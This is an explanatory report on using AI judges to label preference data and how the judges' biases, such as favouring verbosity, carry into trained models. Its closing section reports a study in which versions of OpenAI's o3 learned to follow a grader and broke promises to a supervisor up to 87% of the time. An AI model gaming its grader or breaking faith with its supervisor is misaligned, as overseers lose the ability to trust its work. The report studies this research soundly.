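A developer can avoid this uncertainty by having the judge compare the responses on one criterion per call, instead of asking for an overall verdict. A program then combines the results by a rule the developer has written. The judge can't reweight the criteria because it never combines them, and the developer can change the weights without running the judge again. For three of the four judges in JudgeProfile, combining criteria this way worked better than naming them in the prompt.

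The rule for combining criteria determines how much a mistake on one of them matters. If a judge is right on each of five criteria 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Under a rule that disqualifies a response for failing any criterion, a single mistake can reverse the result. In a weighted sum, reversing the judgment on a criterion with a weight of 0.1 changes the total by only 0.2.

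The judge should usually see both responses in each call. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that when judges scored responses one at a time against a rubric, the noise was 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, more than the median improvement researchers had reported (0.28 points). The paper attributes this problem to scoring responses separately, not to using language models as judges. Some criteria are also hard to score without a comparison. Jia and colleagues note that no universal standard defines how much analysis makes a response "in-depth", though it may be easy to say which of two responses goes deeper. However, showing both responses brings back position bias, so each criterion needs a call in each order, and five criteria take ten calls instead of two.

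Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each criterion in a separate call, instead of scoring them all together, changed the scores considerably but kept the models in the same order. A rule that depends on exact scores, such as one that rejects any response below 3 for safety, would need recalibrating.

*PReMISE* (2026) proposes testing any rubric by checking whether the judge predicts human preferences better with it than without it. This test suits a developer who wants to know what people would choose. It would be the wrong test for a rubric meant to correct people's choices, for example by penalising padding that human raters tend to reward.

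### Qualities that no list names

An experienced editor may see that one essay works and another doesn't, yet struggle to explain why. The editor's reasons may be incomplete, and a judge using them could reward a lifeless essay that meets every criterion. This is the most serious objection to replacing an overall verdict with a list of criteria. Chang's criticism of weighted sums supports it, since the value of one quality can depend on the others. A joke that improves a friendly letter may ruin a letter of condolence, even if the two letters are otherwise equally clear and warm.

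Lists also tend to favour what is easy to check. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in their source material because annotators could not label them reliably. Some called for a subjective preference, and others were ambiguous or depended on missing information. Removing them was reasonable for a benchmark that needs definite answers, but a developer who did the same when writing a standard could leave out something users care about. The single principle that succeeded in Kundu and colleagues' experiments was broad enough to cover cases that a list might have missed.

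A defender of written criteria can reply by adding overall impression to the list and giving it a weight. Suppose correctness counts for 0.5, brevity for 0.2, detail for 0.15 and overall impression for 0.15. On the egg pair, the first three criteria put the short response ahead by 0.05. Overall impression can extend that lead to 0.20 or turn it into a deficit of 0.10. It decides this close case, but a response with the wrong boiling time would still lose if overall impression were its only advantage.

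This reply loses some of the clarity that made written criteria attractive, because part of the standard is again unstated. It also leaves open whose impression counts. The objection depends on an editor's trained judgment, which a model judge may not share. When rating the psychological depth of stories, for instance, model judges agreed with one another far more than with human readers. A judge's overall impression may reflect expertise or just a preference for short sentences.

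A developer can check whether the written criteria leave something out by having experts compare pairs on which the criteria and the judge's overall impression disagree. If the experts agree with the impression and can say what is missing, the developer can add it to the criteria. If they can't say why they agree, their verdicts are still a reason to keep the overall impression in the judging rule, at least for that kind of writing.

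## What the judge's standard does to a model trained on its verdicts

If a developer trains a model on the verdicts of a judge that favours detail, the model may become wordier for everyone, including people who need a short answer, such as a cook at the stove. Training can turn even a slight preference for detail in the verdicts into a strong tendency in the model.

### From labels to behaviour

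The reward model comes first. Suppose a label gives response A a probability p of being the better one. The reward model assigns scores r(A) and r(B), and training minimises

−p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals the label p, so the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.9 gives 2.2. If the labels are plain wins and losses, p is in effect the share of similar pairs that A's kind of response wins.

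During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β, so that training doesn't end in high-scoring gibberish. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give the result that perfect optimisation would reach:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β).

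Suppose a model starts out writing the long and short egg answers equally often, and the labels favour the long one in 60% of such pairs. With β = 0.1, the odds of the long answer rise to about 58 to 1, so the model would write it 98% of the time. If the labels favoured the long answer in 75% of pairs, the model would write it practically always. Real training may stop well short of this limit, but the closer it gets, the more the result depends on which answer the labels favour rather than how often they favour it.

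Pairs in which neither response is better are a particular problem. If people split evenly on the egg pair, the score gap is zero and training doesn't push the model toward either answer. If a judge consistently favors the detailed answer, picking it 90 times out of 100, the gap is 2.2 and the model learns to favor detailed answers too, even though the judge's preference was arbitrary.

The reward model adds errors of its own. It learns from responses that the starting model wrote, but as training changes that model, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Lee and colleagues avoided this in some runs by having the judge score each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. That removes the reward model's errors, but the model is still trained to meet the judge's standard.

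### Are human labels noisy but unslanted?

A common rule of thumb compares the two sources of labels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) puts the same contrast in a table and says only that human feedback is "often described" this way. Srivastava and Aggarwal turn it into equations:

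human score = true score + random error

AI score = true score + δ(response).

The random error averages to zero, so its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of labels N grows. The term δ is a fixed bias, such as a preference for verbosity, so more labels don't remove it, and reinforcement learning can't separate it from the true score. The algebra is sound, but it assumes that human errors average to zero, and none of these three works supports that assumption with a measurement.

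*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closest to measuring how consistently a judge's preferences differ from people's. For each source of labels, it compared one label with the majority of three others from the same source. Human labels differed from the human majority 35% of the time, while GPT-4's labels differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% and 66%). Because GPT-4 seldom contradicted itself but disagreed with people on about a third of pairs, this is good evidence that AI labels are steady and differ systematically from human ones.

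Comparing human labels with the human majority gives no evidence that the labels are unslanted, because a group can't be slanted relative to its own majority. If 60% of raters favour padded responses, that preference becomes the standard, and the disagreement of the other raters counts as noise.

*AlpacaFarm* also found that noise in human labels affects training. As models trained on human labels scored higher with their reward model, people's preference for them rose and then fell. Models trained on GPT-4's labels showed no such decline, but GPT-4 also evaluated them, so this evaluation may have missed one. The decline did appear with simulated labels when the researchers varied the simulated annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the labels, which suggests that noise was part of the cause.

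### An invented example

Take 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. By the developer's intended standard, the longer response is better in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300. Human labels are right 75% of the time in both groups, and their errors are independent. AI labels are right 97% of the time when the longer response is better and 40% of the time when the shorter one is.

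| | Longer is better (700 pairs) | Shorter is better (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct human labels | 525 | 225 | 750 |
| Correct AI labels | 679 | 120 | 799 |
| Pairs a reward model gets right after learning from many human labels | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Pairs a reward model gets right after learning from many AI labels | 700 | 0 | 700 |

The AI labels are more accurate overall, but they produce the worse reward model. In the second group, 225 human labels favour the shorter response and 75 favour the longer one, so a reward model trained on enough such labels learns to prefer the shorter. Only 120 of the AI labels favour the shorter response and 180 favour the longer one, so a model trained on them learns to prefer the longer. More labels with the same split would only strengthen that preference.

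The human labels have this advantage only if the reward model can distinguish the two groups, perhaps because users in the second group mention that they are in a hurry. If it can't, all the pairs form a single pool, in which the human labels favor the longer response 600 times and the AI labels favor it 859 times. Trained on either set of labels, the model learns to prefer the longer response and gets 700 pairs right.

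Human labels also have this advantage only when there are many of them. With three human labels for a given kind of request, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. It takes about eleven to lower that to 3%, the error rate of a single AI label in the first group. A developer with a small budget and mostly first-group requests would do better with the AI labels.

### When human errors lean too

Suppose the raters skim and lean towards longer responses, so they are right 90% of the time when the longer response is better and 40% of the time when the shorter one is. That makes 630 + 120 = 750 correct labels, the same 75% as before. But the reward model now learns the wrong preference for pairs where the shorter response is better, even from human labels. It would learn the same preference from the AI labels, which cost less.

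A milder bias does less damage. If the raters are right 80% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second, the overall figure is again 75%, but the reward model still learns the right preference in both. Biases that differ from rater to rater can also cancel out. To learn the right preferences, the reward model needs more than half the labels to be right in each group it can distinguish, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether they are.

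There is a fair amount of evidence that human labels are biased. MultiPref's human raters, for example, favored verbose responses. Lambert, who states the rule of thumb, also lists systematic biases in human preference data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) shows that researchers can detect such biases by estimating how much each label affected the reward model.

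*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested people and models on a related task, estimating what share of a group would call a piece of text toxic. People systematically guessed too low. A single model's estimates had less bias and less variance, and were about as accurate as pooling three to five labels from the group itself. A hired rater who has to infer what users want is doing something similar, although choosing the better response is not the same task as estimating a group's view of toxicity.

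Checking a judge against people can also mislead if those people share a bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated statistical tests of whether a model can stand in for human annotators. When the humans shared a bias that the model lacked, a better model agreed with them less, and its pass rate fell to about 90%.

### What happened when researchers trained on AI labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human and judge feedback, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained one model on human labels and another on a judge's labels, then had people compare both models' responses with the starting model's. For harmlessness, people rated each response on its own, because many responses were equally safe. The researchers also estimated what the results would have been if the responses had been equally long.

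| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | AI feedback, length-adjusted | Human feedback, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the starting model | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the starting model | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, AI and human feedback did about equally well, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. On harmlessness, where the starting model's harmless rate was 64%, AI feedback did significantly better. Consistent labels would help in this way if the judge's standard suited the task, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

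Summaries from the starting model averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human feedback and 164 after training on AI feedback. Both kinds of feedback lengthened the summaries by nearly the same amount, and adjusting for length removed more than half of each trained model's lead over the starting model. If the AI labels were biased toward longer summaries, the human labels were too.

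Human evaluation at the end can detect a difference that the evaluators care about. In the invented example, suppose each trained model always writes the length its reward model prefers. The two models write alike on 700 requests, where evaluators would split evenly and choose each model 350 times. On the other 300, evaluators who are right 75% of the time would choose the model trained on human labels 225 times. That model would win 575 of the 1,000 comparisons, and a few hundred comparisons would probably be enough to reveal the difference.

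But evaluators can't detect a bias they share with the labels. If they are right only 40% of the time in the second group, the better model wins 470 of the 1,000 comparisons. Even with good evaluators, a 57.5% win rate wouldn't show that the whole difference came from one kind of request, unless someone broke the results down.

Lee and colleagues also used an AI judge before the human evaluation. They narrowed each training run to four versions that scored well with the reward model, then chose one based on a language model's estimate of each one's win rate and their own reading of a dozen examples. The judge's standard may therefore have partly affected the model trained on human labels too.

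### Winning more comparisons with worse answers

A model can win more comparisons while satisfying people less often. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Tencent on labels from ChatGPT. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's responses more often than before, but the share of responses that satisfied them fell by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the extra wins to better style and the lower satisfaction to less correct and less truthful responses.

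They traced the problem to the labels by checking samples of 500 pairs against human judgment. ChatGPT's labels were right on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. On problems with a definite answer, ChatGPT tended to score detailed and stylish responses higher.

A judge with 56% accuracy may have a systematic bias, which a reward model trained on its verdicts would not average away as it might random errors. Suppose the correct response is the more detailed one in half the pairs, and the judge is right on 80% of those and 30% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 55%, and the reward model learns to prefer the more detailed response whether or not it is correct.

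To fix this, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each final answer with a known solution for these problems, instead of asking it which response was better. Correct responses automatically ranked above incorrect ones. ChatGPT then ranked the correct responses by their reasoning, while the incorrect ones stayed tied. Label accuracy rose to 82% on multiple choice and 80% on mathematics. After training on these labels and extra examples of harmful requests, the model satisfied evaluators 2.08 points more often than the starting model.

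The satisfaction figures are less reliable than the label figures. The evaluation set had 240 prompts, so if each counted once, the model gave 11 fewer satisfactory responses with the basic labels and 5 more with the improved ones.

### Judges related to the model they train

If the judge is stronger than the model it trains, the improvement could be only a transfer of the stronger model's abilities. Lee and colleagues tested this by using the smallest PaLM 2 model to label summaries for a model of the same size. The small model judged poorly, agreeing with human labels only 62.7% of the time and picking the same slot on 56% of pairs after the responses swapped places. Even so, people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with a large judge's labels.

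The noise argument predicts this result, because the preference that remains after averaging over both orders can be weak and still favour the better response. In another test, the researchers used the model they were about to train as the judge. It scored its own responses for helpfulness and honesty, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise a better response more often than it writes one.

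Training a model on a judge's verdicts is unlikely to correct mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise. GPT-5 and a related OpenAI model both tended to pass each other's failing code, so training either on the other's verdicts could reinforce their shared errors. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that such flaws may grow and become harder to identify if each generation of models helps train the next.

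*Under the Surface* (2024) directly tested whether models take on a judge's preferences. It found that language models' pairwise choices followed crude heuristics more closely than people's choices did, and that models trained on those choices developed preferences that diverged from human ones. Its judges included GPT-3, so the effect may differ in size with current judges. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) had warned that a judge's preference for length could lead to needlessly long responses. Lee and colleagues' summaries show why a study of this effect needs a model trained on human labels for comparison, since people may also reward longer responses.

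### Adding human labels

The obvious compromise is to mix the two kinds of label, but a small share of human labels may not be enough. In the second group of the invented example, human labels favour the shorter response 75% of the time and AI labels 40%. If a share h of the labels comes from people, the shorter response wins overall only when

0.75h + 0.40(1 − h) > 0.5,

which requires h to be above 2/7, or about 29%. A developer who adds 1,000 human labels to 10,000 AI labels in this group still trains the reward model to prefer the longer response. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing on summaries. The model trained on both kinds of label beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, an insignificant difference.

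Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose using the human labels to measure the judge's lean. The judge labels the pairs that people have already labelled, and training minimises

AI loss on the large set − (AI loss − human loss) on the small set.

A further weighting adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets. In the example, the judge favours the shorter response 35 percentage points less often than people do. Adding 35 to the judge's 40% gives 75%, which restores the right preference. Xia and colleagues report results close to those from training entirely on human labels.

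The method treats the human labels as accurate, so it replaces the judge's bias with whatever bias people have. It also saves few human labels unless the judge tends to be right on the same pairs as people. If the judge's errors are unrelated to people's errors, as they could be in the example, a developer with 30 human labels in the second group would get a more reliable answer from those labels alone than from the corrected AI labels.

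*ABC-Align* (2026) also uses trusted labels to correct AI ones. It cites a proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are. This is discouraging for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better judge.

Which pairs people label also matters. Ai2, a research institute, developed a method that sends some pairs to people and the rest to a model. Human labels helped most on requests that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. Ai2 suggests that simple requests may not need human labels and that the most complex may be just as hard for people as for models.

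### Learning to follow the grader

A model trained on a judge's labels may learn to write at length without learning that a judge exists. Or it may learn that something is scoring its work and try to produce whatever scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the scorer rewards what the developer intends.

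Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. One set described an OpenAI where the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and the other set described the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that tries to satisfy the grader should break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards completion.

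They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

Tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more often as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

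The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on a judge's pairwise verdicts. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to extend beyond code, because working out what a grader rewards scores well in many settings. A model with this tendency would try to infer a judge's unstated standard. If the judge tends to choose long answers, the model would write them when it predicts that judge will score it, and might write short ones for a human evaluator it predicts will prefer them.
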